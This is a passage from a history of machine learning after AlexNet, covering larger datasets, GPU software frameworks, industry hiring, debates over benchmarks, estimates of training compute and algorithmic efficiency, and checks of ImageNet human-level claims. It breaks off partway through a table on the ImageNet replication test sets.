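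Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer residual network on these pictures for two months, using 50 GPUs, and then trained it further on ImageNet. Its first guess was right for 79.2% of photographs, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. On COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the score rose from 34.3 to 37.4 out of 100. When they trained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures, each tripling of the data added roughly the same number of points.

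About 250 times as many pictures removed only 8% of the errors on ImageNet, whereas the power law would predict more than 80%. But the law applies when the added pictures are of the same kind and have equally good labels, and Google's collection differed in both respects. Sun and colleagues also thought they had underestimated the value of the data, because they had time for only four passes through it instead of about ten, and their methods came from experience with a million images. The extra pictures helped a larger network more, adding 3 points on COCO for a network of 152 layers but less than 2 for one of 50 layers.

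In image recognition, the big gain from data came in 2012. After that, data contributed more to progress in speech and translation, because researchers in those fields moved to larger datasets.

### Software that did the calculus

Krizhevsky wrote his own GPU code for AlexNet. Within about two years, most researchers no longer had to.

His code depended on CUDA, a system the chip maker Nvidia announced in 2006. Before CUDA, programmers who wanted to use a GPU for other work had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia had not designed CUDA for neural networks, and few people wanted it at first. Downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009, and Hinton told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards. According to Understanding AI, he then asked Nvidia for a free card, and the company refused.

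Even with CUDA, researchers had to work out the slope of the error for every weight and write fast GPU code for every type of layer. A series of free programs, called frameworks, took over both of these laborious jobs.

| Software | Made by | What it automated |
|---|---|---|
| Theano (by 2010) | University of Montreal | Turned a formula into its gradients and into GPU code |
| Caffe (2013) | University of California, Berkeley | Built a convolutional network from a text file that listed its layers |
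| cuDNN (2014) | Nvidia | Supplied fast GPU routines for common layers, for use inside other frameworks |
| TensorFlow (2015) | Google | Ran the same model on one computer, many computers or a phone |
| PyTorch (2017) | Facebook | Found gradients for ordinary Python programs, even if the network's structure changed from one example to the next |

A framework finds gradients by recording each operation in the network. It has a rule for the slope of every basic operation, such as multiplying or squaring, and it multiplies these slopes together. The toy network at the start of this history had an input of 2, a second weight of 0.8 and an output that was 0.2 too low. The slopes along the path from the first weight to the squared error are 2, 0.8 and −0.4, and their product is −0.64, the same answer as before. If a researcher inserts another layer, the framework includes its slope in the product.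 Without a framework, the researcher would have to derive the new formula, program it and check for mistakes, which can be hard to notice because the network often still learns something.

Nvidia reported that its GPU routines, cuDNN, made Caffe run 36% faster on a standard network and use less memory.

Researchers also began to publish their code and trained weights, and to post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, months before a conference or journal would have printed them. Matthew Zeiler, a student at New York University, got early access to the AlexNet paper and code and won the next year's contest. A Berkeley team that included Caffe's creator, Yangqing Jia, built its own version of AlexNet and entered the same contest. Ioffe and Szegedy posted their paper on batch normalisation in February 2015, and the Microsoft team used the method throughout the residual networks that won that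 year's contest. Sun and colleagues could check their own 101-layer residual network against the weights that Microsoft's researchers had released, and found that theirs was about one point more accurate.

This openness had limits. Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two large AI conferences held between 2013 and 2016 and found that only about 6% came with code. The frameworks' contribution is also hard to quantify, because they mainly let more people try more ideas.

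### Companies buy the researchers

In December 2012, two months after the ImageNet result, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever put their new company, DNNresearch, up for auction. It had three people and no products. According to the journalist Cade Metz, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Google won with a bid of $44 million and completed the purchase in March 2013. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

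Other companies also set up laboratories. Facebook hired LeCun to start one in 2013, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford, a founder of the Google Brain team, in 2014. OpenAI began in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based partly on interviews, traces the large advantage of Google and Facebook to how they earned their money. Both sold advertising aimed at individual users, so they already had enormous amounts of data and the computers to process it.

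The AI Index, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University, shows how quickly money and people moved:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Venture capital for US AI start-ups, 2013 to 2017 | 4.5 times as much |
| All US venture capital, 2013 to 2017 | 2.1 times as much |
| Attendance at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, 2012 to 2018 | 4.8 times as high |
| New North American AI PhDs who took jobs in industry, 2010 to 2019 | from 44% to 66% |
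| New North American AI PhDs who took jobs in universities, 2010 to 2019 | from 42% to 24% |

Some of the growth in AI investment may reflect start-ups calling themselves AI companies to attract investors. The movement of people is harder to explain that way. In early 2015 the taxi company Uber hired about 40 people from a single robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

Most of this money came after the first gains, so it can't have caused them. AlexNet was built at a university and trained on two ordinary graphics cards. Companies later produced a large share of the best-known results, including batch normalisation, residual networks, AlphaGo and the transformer. Universities still contributed some of the main ideas. Attention and GANs came from the University of Montreal, and Libratus came from Carnegie Mellon. Company money made the clearest difference in projects that needed many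 engineers and a lot of hardware, such as AlphaGo and Google's translation system.

Companies also gained influence over what researchers worked on. In the 1980s, DARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had held that influence. Ken Church, a former research director at Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters."

### How a contest changed people's minds

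Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in Florence in October 2012. LeCun stood up in the audience and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". He had worked on such networks for more than twenty years, so he was already inclined to agree.

The 2013 contest is better evidence that the result convinced sceptics. By then the vast majority of teams had switched to deep networks, though a few also submitted older methods. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an entry from the National University of Singapore that used a "traditional framework" and had a top-5 error of 22.4%, which would have put it second in 2012. The team's best entry, which drew on AlexNet, had an error of 13.0%. The University of Oxford entered a layered version of Fisher vectors, the method behind the 2011 winner, and got 23.1%, while its best entry got 15.2%. These groups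 knew the older methods well and could see the difference in their own results. In 2014 almost all of the 36 teams used convolutional networks.

The contest was persuasive because everyone had worked from the same photographs and the gap was far too large to be luck. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning". He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might never have accepted it.

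### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarks made AI research faster, but argue that they turned it into a "monoculture", like a farm that grows a single crop. A benchmark usually scores methods only on accuracy, though researchers might also want a method that people can understand, that needs little data or electricity, or that has a sound mathematical theory. In the 1980s and 1990s, many papers included a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made it easy to see which methods learned from few examples. Later papers mostly replaced the graph with a table of final scores.

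They also argue that incentives favor improving existing deep networks. These networks reliably become more accurate with more data and computing power, so a researcher who needs a record score to publish in a leading venue is safest making a small improvement to the current best one. Companies have similar incentives, because a larger network is a more predictable investment than a new idea. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the process reinforces itself, because people can't easily judge a deep network by examining how it works and so rely even more on its scores.

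As evidence, Koch and Peterson estimated the number of papers on different families of methods from 1993 to 2018. The number on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while the number on other methods stayed about the same and so fell as a share of the field. Some researchers were uneasy at the time. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS in 2017, compared deep learning to alchemy because people could make it work without understanding why. LeCun answered that giving up a successful method because it lacks a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

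The publication counts show that deep learning displaced other methods, but not that benchmarks caused this. Researchers would also have switched if deep learning was better at the tasks they cared about. Benchmarks had been common for about 25 years before AlexNet, and during that time support vector machines, Bayesian methods, decision trees and neural networks all had followers. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety to the limited data and computing power of the period, which kept the methods close in accuracy, and to reviewers who still valued qualities besides accuracy.

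Benchmarks can also break up a consensus. In DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon, and it won decisively the following year. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering". AlexNet's results broke up the consensus behind hand-designed features in much the same way. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers put the test data online for everyone to reuse, against statisticians' advice, and the results were useful anyway. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, also credit much of the progress in their field to shared goals such as recognising objects.

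The criticism applies better to small improvements than to large ones. *Position* (2026), which proposes judging research by its ideas, cites studies in which a different test set or random starting point made more difference than the reported gain. AlexNet's lead of nearly ten points was too large to be explained this way. A researcher who spends a year on a gain of 0.2 points may learn very little, and Koch and Peterson are probably right that the publication system encouraged such work. It is unknown whether the neglected methods would have achieved more with the same attention.

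### Who gained from the change

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied how the switch affected researchers' careers. They followed 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine learning conference, between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones. They then compared the score with the papers' citation rank among all papers from the same conference and year.

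Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made no clear difference to researchers' citations. From 2013 on, researchers ranked about two percentile points lower in citations in years when their new papers were ten points more similar to their old ones. They also published about 0.3 more papers a year at the two conferences. People who had been successful before, or who worked in established teams, were slower to change direction. The shift therefore gave less prominent researchers an opportunity, even though the established ones stayed in the field.

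Two percentile points is a small effect, and the study could measure it only for people who kept publishing at these conferences. The similarity score also measures how far researchers moved from their earlier work, not whether they moved to deep learning. The finding fits Koch and Peterson's account of incentives, since it suggests that researchers could benefit from leaving older work behind. But papers on a more successful method would attract more citations even in a field with no bias towards benchmarks.

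## How much was due to computing power and how much to better methods?

The photographs in the ImageNet challenge stayed the same after 2012, so the later fall in the error rate came from more computing power, better methods or both. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributed about 65% of the improvement between AlexNet and a 50-layer residual network of 2015 to better methods and the rest to more computing power. This estimate is very uncertain. Computing power grew much faster in some fields than in others, and some new methods were useful only because it grew.

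### Counting the operations

Training compute can be worked out from the design of a network. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications to classify one photograph, and an addition goes with each, so the number of operations is twice that. Backpropagation takes about twice as many operations as the forward calculation, which makes the total for one training example three times as large. The Toronto team went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times:

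1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

Researchers often measure training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training AlexNet took about 0.0056 petaflop/s-days.

An estimate from AlexNet's running time gives almost the same answer. It ran for about five and a half days on two GPUs, each capable of at most 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second (0.00158 petaflop/s), and programs typically used about a third of a GPU's capacity. The total is therefore 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

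In OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, Amodei and Hernandez (2018) used these two methods to estimate the training compute of well-known systems, aiming to be accurate within a factor of two or three. The table gives some of their results. The figure for AlphaGo Zero is the one Carey (2018) used in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a commentary on their work.

| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlexNet |
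|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0056 | 1 |
| DQN (Atari games) | 2013 | 0.000027 | 1/200 |
| First GAN | 2014 | under 0.006 | about 1 at most |
| Translation network with attention | 2014 | 0.018 | 3 |
| VGG (19-layer image network) | 2014 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 152-layer residual network | 2015 | 0.12 | 21 |
| Xception (image network) | 2016 | 5 | 890 |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | 79 | 14,000 |
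| Transformer | 2017 | 0.089 | 16 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1,860 | 330,000 |

Training compute rose about 300,000-fold in the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months on average. If it had doubled every two years, it would have grown about sixfold.

Some of these estimates are much less certain than others. The published training run for Google's translation system comes to about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied this by about 32 because Google trained the version it put into service on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but with one pass through the data instead of ten. Their estimate for the transformer is about a third of the one its designers gave.

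The 300,000-fold rise depends on the figure for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times less than the earlier estimate. This is about 1,400 times AlexNet's total and would mean a doubling roughly every six months. Google's translation system used the most computation of any system from the period in the same database, at 14,000 times AlexNet's total. The evidence therefore supports a rise of several thousandfold or more, but the 300,000-fold figure is uncertain.

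### More chips and longer training

Faster chips explain only a small part of the growth. Xception trained on 60 GPUs for 30 days, compared with two GPUs and five and a half days for AlexNet, and each of its GPUs was about 5.4 times as fast. The increase in training compute was

30 × 5.5 × 5.4 ≈ 890.

With the same number of chips and the same training time, it would have been 5.4.

Amodei and Hernandez likewise found that computing power grew mainly because researchers used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014 most projects used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. Researchers usually gave each chip different training examples and then combined the corrections to the weights, but the benefit of adding chips this way soon shrank. In 2016 and 2017 they got around this limit by training on very large batches of examples and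 by building programs, such as AlphaGo Zero, that could generate their own training games on many chips in parallel. Google also built its own chips for neural networks. Some of the growth in computing power therefore came from better methods.

It was also expensive. AlexNet's two graphics cards had cost about $1,000 at launch prices. Carey estimated that computing for the AlphaGo Zero project cost roughly $10 million, based on what DeepMind had reportedly spent on hardware and what Google charged customers for similar chips. He noted that training compute was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. At that rate, the largest projects would cost $200 billion, about 1% of the US economy, within five or six years, so the trend had to slow down. Growth has continued at a lower rate, with the training compute of leading language models increasing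 fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

### Two estimates of the doubling time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 123 systems instead of 15. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months from 1952 to 2010, about as fast as chips improved, and every 5.7 months after that. Over five years, doubling every 5.7 months produces growth of about 1,500-fold, compared with about 200,000-fold at the earlier estimate of 3.4 months.

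The two teams mostly disagree because they looked at different periods.

| Systems | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 15 systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 31 systems | September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months |
| The same, without the seven largest for their time | September 2012 to December 2017 | 4.5 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 93 systems | September 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months |

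The larger collection gives almost the same doubling time as the smaller one for nearly the same years, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. Sevilla and colleagues think that a separate group of very large projects began with AlphaGo in late 2015, when a few companies started to spend far more than others. In their view, the 3.4-month figure mixes these projects with ordinary research. They say they judged by eye which systems belonged to the group, and they used the older, higher estimates for the AlphaGo programs. But leaving the group out changes the doubling time by less than a month, so training compute clearly grew much faster after about 2010 than before.

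AlexNet was unusual for its accuracy but not for the amount of computation used to train it. Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump in training computation in 2012, and their results barely change if the period of faster growth starts in 2010. Researchers had already trained networks with more weights than AlexNet, and others had used GPUs.

### Major results that needed little computation

The table of training compute also includes several results that changed the field but needed little computation. DQN used about a two-hundredth as much as AlexNet. The first GAN used no more than AlexNet, and the network that introduced attention used only about three times as much as AlexNet. The first published tests of Adam, a rule for adjusting weights that became a standard choice, used less than an eighth as much.

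Comparisons between systems with similar goals show the same thing. By Epoch AI's estimates, GoogLeNet used about a seventh as much training compute as VGG, which it beat in the 2014 ImageNet contest. DeepStack, the poker program with neural networks, used about a fortieth as much as Libratus, though in their matches the two programs faced different professionals and not each other. An entry in Epoch's database that appears to be Quoc Le's nine-layer network lists slightly more computation than AlexNet used, but the network was much less accurate than an enlarged version of AlexNet.

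These cases show that computation was not enough without a good method. They are weaker evidence that computation didn't matter, because the table counts only the final training run. A team may train dozens of versions of a network before finding one that works, and faster chips let it try more versions in the same time. Many of the ideas that first needed little computation also achieved their best-known results later, in larger systems. For example, attention was used in Google's translation system, and GANs were used in Nvidia's system for generating high-resolution faces.

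### The same accuracy for less work

A better method can make a network more accurate or let it reach the same accuracy with less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the reduction in computation. They trained a copy of AlexNet, whose five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of photographs. Then they trained newer networks and compared how many operations each needed to match that score. The total reduction is the factor by which the number of passes through the photographs fell, multiplied by the factor by which the number of operations per pass fell.

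| Network | Year | Saving in passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, for example, needed 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it reached the target in an eleventh of the passes. By 2017, reaching the target took 21 times less computation than AlexNet had needed, and by 2019 it took 44 times less, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years, would have made the same training 11 times cheaper over that time.

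Hernandez and Brown credited five changes: connecting units more sparsely, batch normalisation, residual connections, automatic searches for good designs, and choosing the right size of network for the task. They did not separate the effects systematically, but they ran a few tests. Shrinking a 50-layer residual network to a more suitable size made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's level. They couldn't get ShuffleNet to learn at all without batch normalisation.

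The exact figure of 44 depends partly on choices that have little to do with the quality of the methods. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if the Toronto team had stopped there, the saving would have been only 30-fold. The researchers also lowered the step size of the newer networks more smoothly during training, which often doubled or quadrupled the measured saving but made no meaningful difference to the final accuracy.

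The larger problem is that this approach ignores progress towards anything that nobody had done before. It starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out the move from hand-designed features to deep networks, the biggest change in image recognition in the period. Including that move would require an estimate of how much computation the 2011 method would have needed to match AlexNet, and it's possible that no amount would have been enough. Hernandez and Brown suggested that a scaled-up DQN might have needed 1,000 or more times as much computation as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. They therefore thought the 44-fold figure probably underestimated the progress in methods.

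In other fields, the computation needed fell faster, though over shorter periods. In English-to-French translation, the 2017 transformer passed the score of the 2014 encoder-decoder network with 61 times less computation. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the computation. A single laboratory made this gain within about a year, so it doesn't show how fast a whole field improves.

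Counting operations also misses some savings in money. Entrants in DAWNBench, a contest for fast and cheap training, cut the cost of matching the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed for the same accuracy had fallen only about tenfold by 2019. Cheaper chips, lower cloud prices and programs that used the chips more fully contributed to the rest of the savings.

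### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. He wanted to see how much later methods would have improved it. The network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 small images. The 1989 images appear to be lost, so he made similar ones from the MNIST dataset. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while the copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then added newer methods one after another.

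| Version | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| With a measure of error designed for choosing between categories | 23 | 87 |
| With a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 |
| With training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| With dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 32 |

The errors fell by 61% with the same labelled images and a network of the same size. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this as a gain without additional computation, but training took about three and a half times as many passes, which would have made it more than a week longer in 1989. Karpathy found that training the old version for longer made little difference. The extra computation was useful only because the shifted images and dropout gave the network something new to learn on each pass.

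He also trained the network on a larger set of 50,000 digits. It made 54 errors with the old methods and 24 with the modern ones.

| | 7,291 digits | 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

Better methods and extra data together removed 58 errors, but the credit each gets depends on which change is made first. If the methods change first, they remove 50 errors and the extra data removes 8. If the data comes first, it removes 28 and the methods remove 30. Neither order is more correct, so a natural solution is to average them. Methods then get (50 + 30) / 2 = 40 errors, or 69% of the improvement, and data gets (8 + 28) / 2 = 18, or 31%.

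Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint gain among partners. The shares always add up to the whole gain. With three causes, the calculation averages over all six possible orders.

### Dividing the credit on ImageNet

To divide the credit between computing power, data and methods in this way, a researcher needs to know how accurate a network would have been with, for example, the methods of 2015 and the computing power of 2012. Nobody ran most of these experiments at the time. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore collected the results of more than 100 networks on ImageNet, and fitted a formula that predicts the share of photographs a network gets right with one guess:

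accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C stands for how well the network is supplied with computation and D for how well it is supplied with data. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, a shortage of either holds the accuracy down. The fitted values are

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute / AlexNet's compute)

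D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (years since 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images / AlexNet's images).

For AlexNet, the years and the logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856 = 0.607, or about 61% of photographs, close to the actual result of around 63%.

The date in the formula represents better methods. If two networks used the same amount of computation and data and the later one was more accurate, the formula attributes the difference to methods. The formula can predict the results of the missing experiments. The next table shows its predictions for networks trained on AlexNet's photographs, with methods from two different years and two amounts of computation.

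| | AlexNet's compute | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Methods of 2015 | 68.8% | 73.2% |

Better methods add 8.1 points if they come before the extra computation and 6.8 if they come after it, for an average of about 7.4. The extra computation adds 5.7 points if it comes first and 4.4 if it comes second, for an average of about 5.1. In this example, methods account for roughly 60% of the gain and computation for 40%.

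Erdil and Besiroglu did the same calculation for pairs of real networks. ResNet-50 (2015) and ResNeXt-101 (2016) are residual networks trained on the usual ImageNet photographs. BiT-L is a later network trained on a much larger collection.

| Comparison | Methods | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | – |
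| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

Better methods were the larger cause of progress in image recognition in the years just after AlexNet, but later networks depended more on computing power and data. Most of the gain from methods came from using computation more efficiently, which accounted for 59.7% of the total improvement between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Making better use of the training photographs accounted for 5.2%.

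The percentages are only rough estimates. In the formula, each year of better methods adds 0.159 to C, and doubling the computation adds 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107, so eight months of new methods (0.107 / 0.159 = 0.67 years) had the same effect as doubling the computing power. When the researchers repeated the fit on random samples of their data, the average was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. If better methods double the productivity of computation every nine months, it becomes about 100 times as productive over five years, compared with about five times for a doubling every 25 months and about 33,000 times for a doubling every four months.

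The data also can't show much about individual years, because most of the networks in the collection come from the later part of the period and the formula assumes that methods improved at a constant rate. The formula attributes to methods any improvement that the date explains, which includes the effects of unmeasured changes over time, such as more careful tuning. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) has the same weakness. It estimates that computation accounts for 56% of the time that newer language models save on professional tasks, and it attributes the remaining 44% to methods.

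The finding that both causes were important is more reliable than the exact split. Hernandez and Brown's 21-fold saving by 2017 falls within the wide range above, and they reached it by training networks instead of fitting a formula to published results. Research on older kinds of software also suggests that both causes mattered. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of software for linear programming, a standard way of planning the best use of limited resources. Between 2001 and 2020, computers became about 20 times faster and the methods about nine times faster. For a harder version of the problem, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the methods became about 50 times faster. In chess, hardware contributed about twice as much as software.

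### Methods that pay off only at scale

Researchers still use this division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists computation, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress, and estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of two to six each year. A single rate like this assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small system as in a large one.

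Several of the methods of 2012 to 2017 don't fit this assumption. Karpathy found no use for residual connections or batch normalisation in the tiny 1989 network, because they mainly help train much larger networks. He also tried a small transformer for images with about as many weights and operations as the 1989 network, and it did worse. But without residual connections, extra computation spent on depth could be wasted. The 152-layer network needed both residual connections and about 21 times AlexNet's training compute.

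An earlier study estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual methods by replacing newer components of small language models with older ones and measuring how much more computation the models then needed to perform equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gave a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement, evidently because some of their benefits overlapped.

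The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated these results to the amounts of computation typical of well-known models, and estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold in 2017 and several hundredfold by 2023.

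A new method's measured advantage can grow with computing power even if the method itself doesn't change. In a simplified example, suppose that an old method's error is proportional to compute^(−0.10) and a new method's to compute^(−0.15), with the same constant. With 10 units of compute, the new method matches the old one with 10^1.5 ≈ 32 units, so it is about three times as efficient. With 1,000 units, it matches the old one with about 32,000, so it is about 32 times as efficient, a tenfold increase in its advantage.

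Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found that better designs lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper, which would mean the same proportional gain at every size. Gundlach and colleagues found the same for most of the changes they tested, with the switch from LSTMs to transformers as the main exception. They calculated that this switch and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text produced 88% of the total gain in efficiency by 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Their largest model had only about 29 million weights, so the estimates for large systems are long extrapolations. Somebody might also still find a better way to train large LSTMs.

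If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the speed of progress in methods also depends on which old system is the starting point. They give the example of a transformer that uses only part of its network for each word, which makes it about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. Because that advantage is constant, a comparison with the ordinary transformer shows no progress from year to year. But the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as the models get larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

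## Did higher scores mean greater ability?

Every estimate of how much computing power or better methods contributed is only as reliable as the benchmark scores it is based on. Later checks found that most of the improvement on ImageNet was real, because networks with higher scores also did better on previously unused photographs. The checks give much less support to the percentages themselves, or to claims, beginning in 2015, that machines had overtaken people.

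### The human score on ImageNet

Brundage and colleagues compared the machines' 98% with a human benchmark of 95%, which came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed annotators a test photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and asked them to choose five categories. Untrained people did badly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first.

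| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice photographs | 500 | 100 |
| Test photographs | 1,500 | 258 |
| Human top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same photographs | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The first annotator made fewer errors than GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, while the second made about twice as many. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list, and more practice would probably have reduced such errors.

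A Microsoft team was the first to get below 5.1%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error of 4.94% for six networks combined and said that it surpassed human-level performance on this challenge. The lead of 0.16 points amounts to about two photographs in the annotator's sample of 1,500. The uncertainty in the human figure is much larger. For an error rate p on n photographs, the standard error is

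√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057,

so the 95% interval for this one person runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%.

He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their system did well at telling similar species apart. The contest includes about 120 breeds of dog, and few people can name a breed such as the komondor. Fine distinctions of this kind caused 37% of the first annotator's errors but only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects caused 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and colour-filtered photographs caused 13%, but Russakovsky and colleagues attributed none of the annotator's errors to either.

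By 2017 the winning error of about 2.3% was clearly lower than the first annotator's. But two people together can do much better than one, because they make different mistakes. Both annotators labelled the same 204 photographs, and at least one of them was right on all but five, an error of 2.4%. GoogLeNet's error on these photographs was 4.9%. "Surpassing humans" in 2015 meant doing very slightly better than one trained annotator, on a test where it helps to know dog breeds and remember a list of 1,000 names.

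### A second set of photographs

For years, researchers had tested one idea after another on the same ImageNet photographs. Some of the gains could have come from fitting quirks of those photographs, much as a student who takes the same exam every year gets better at that exam.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set. They collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, ten for each category, that had been uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave online workers instructions that closely matched the original ones. They then ran public versions of well-known networks on both the original validation photographs and the new set. Counting only each network's first guess, accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

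| Method | Original photographs | New photographs | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (a simple version) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| Residual network, 152 layers (ResNet-152) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| Most accurate network on the original photographs | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-152, accuracy rose by 21.8 points on the old photographs (78.3 − 56.5) and by 23.0 points on the new ones (67.0 − 44.0). The whole gain survived, although both scores fell. The ranking hardly changed either, with ResNet-152 in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th on both sets. A straight line fits the results closely:

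new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

For ResNet-152 this gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7, close to the actual 67.0.

With 10,000 photographs, chance can explain a difference of only about one point. Either the networks had adapted to the old test, or the new photographs were harder. If adaptation was the main cause, later networks should have lost more, because their designers had spent more years tuning on the same pictures. If half of the 21.8-point gain had come from such tuning, the gain on new photographs would have been about 11 points, but it was 23. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every score equally, but the comparisons between networks would still hold if it had.

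There is also direct evidence that slightly harder pictures can produce a fall of this size. In the labelling task, workers selected the pictures in a grid that showed a given object. The team recorded what share of workers selected each picture and used these shares to build three test sets from the same pool. Team members checked all three sets and removed pictures with wrong labels.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected a picture | Average change in accuracy |
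|---|---|---|
| To match the shares for the original photographs | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
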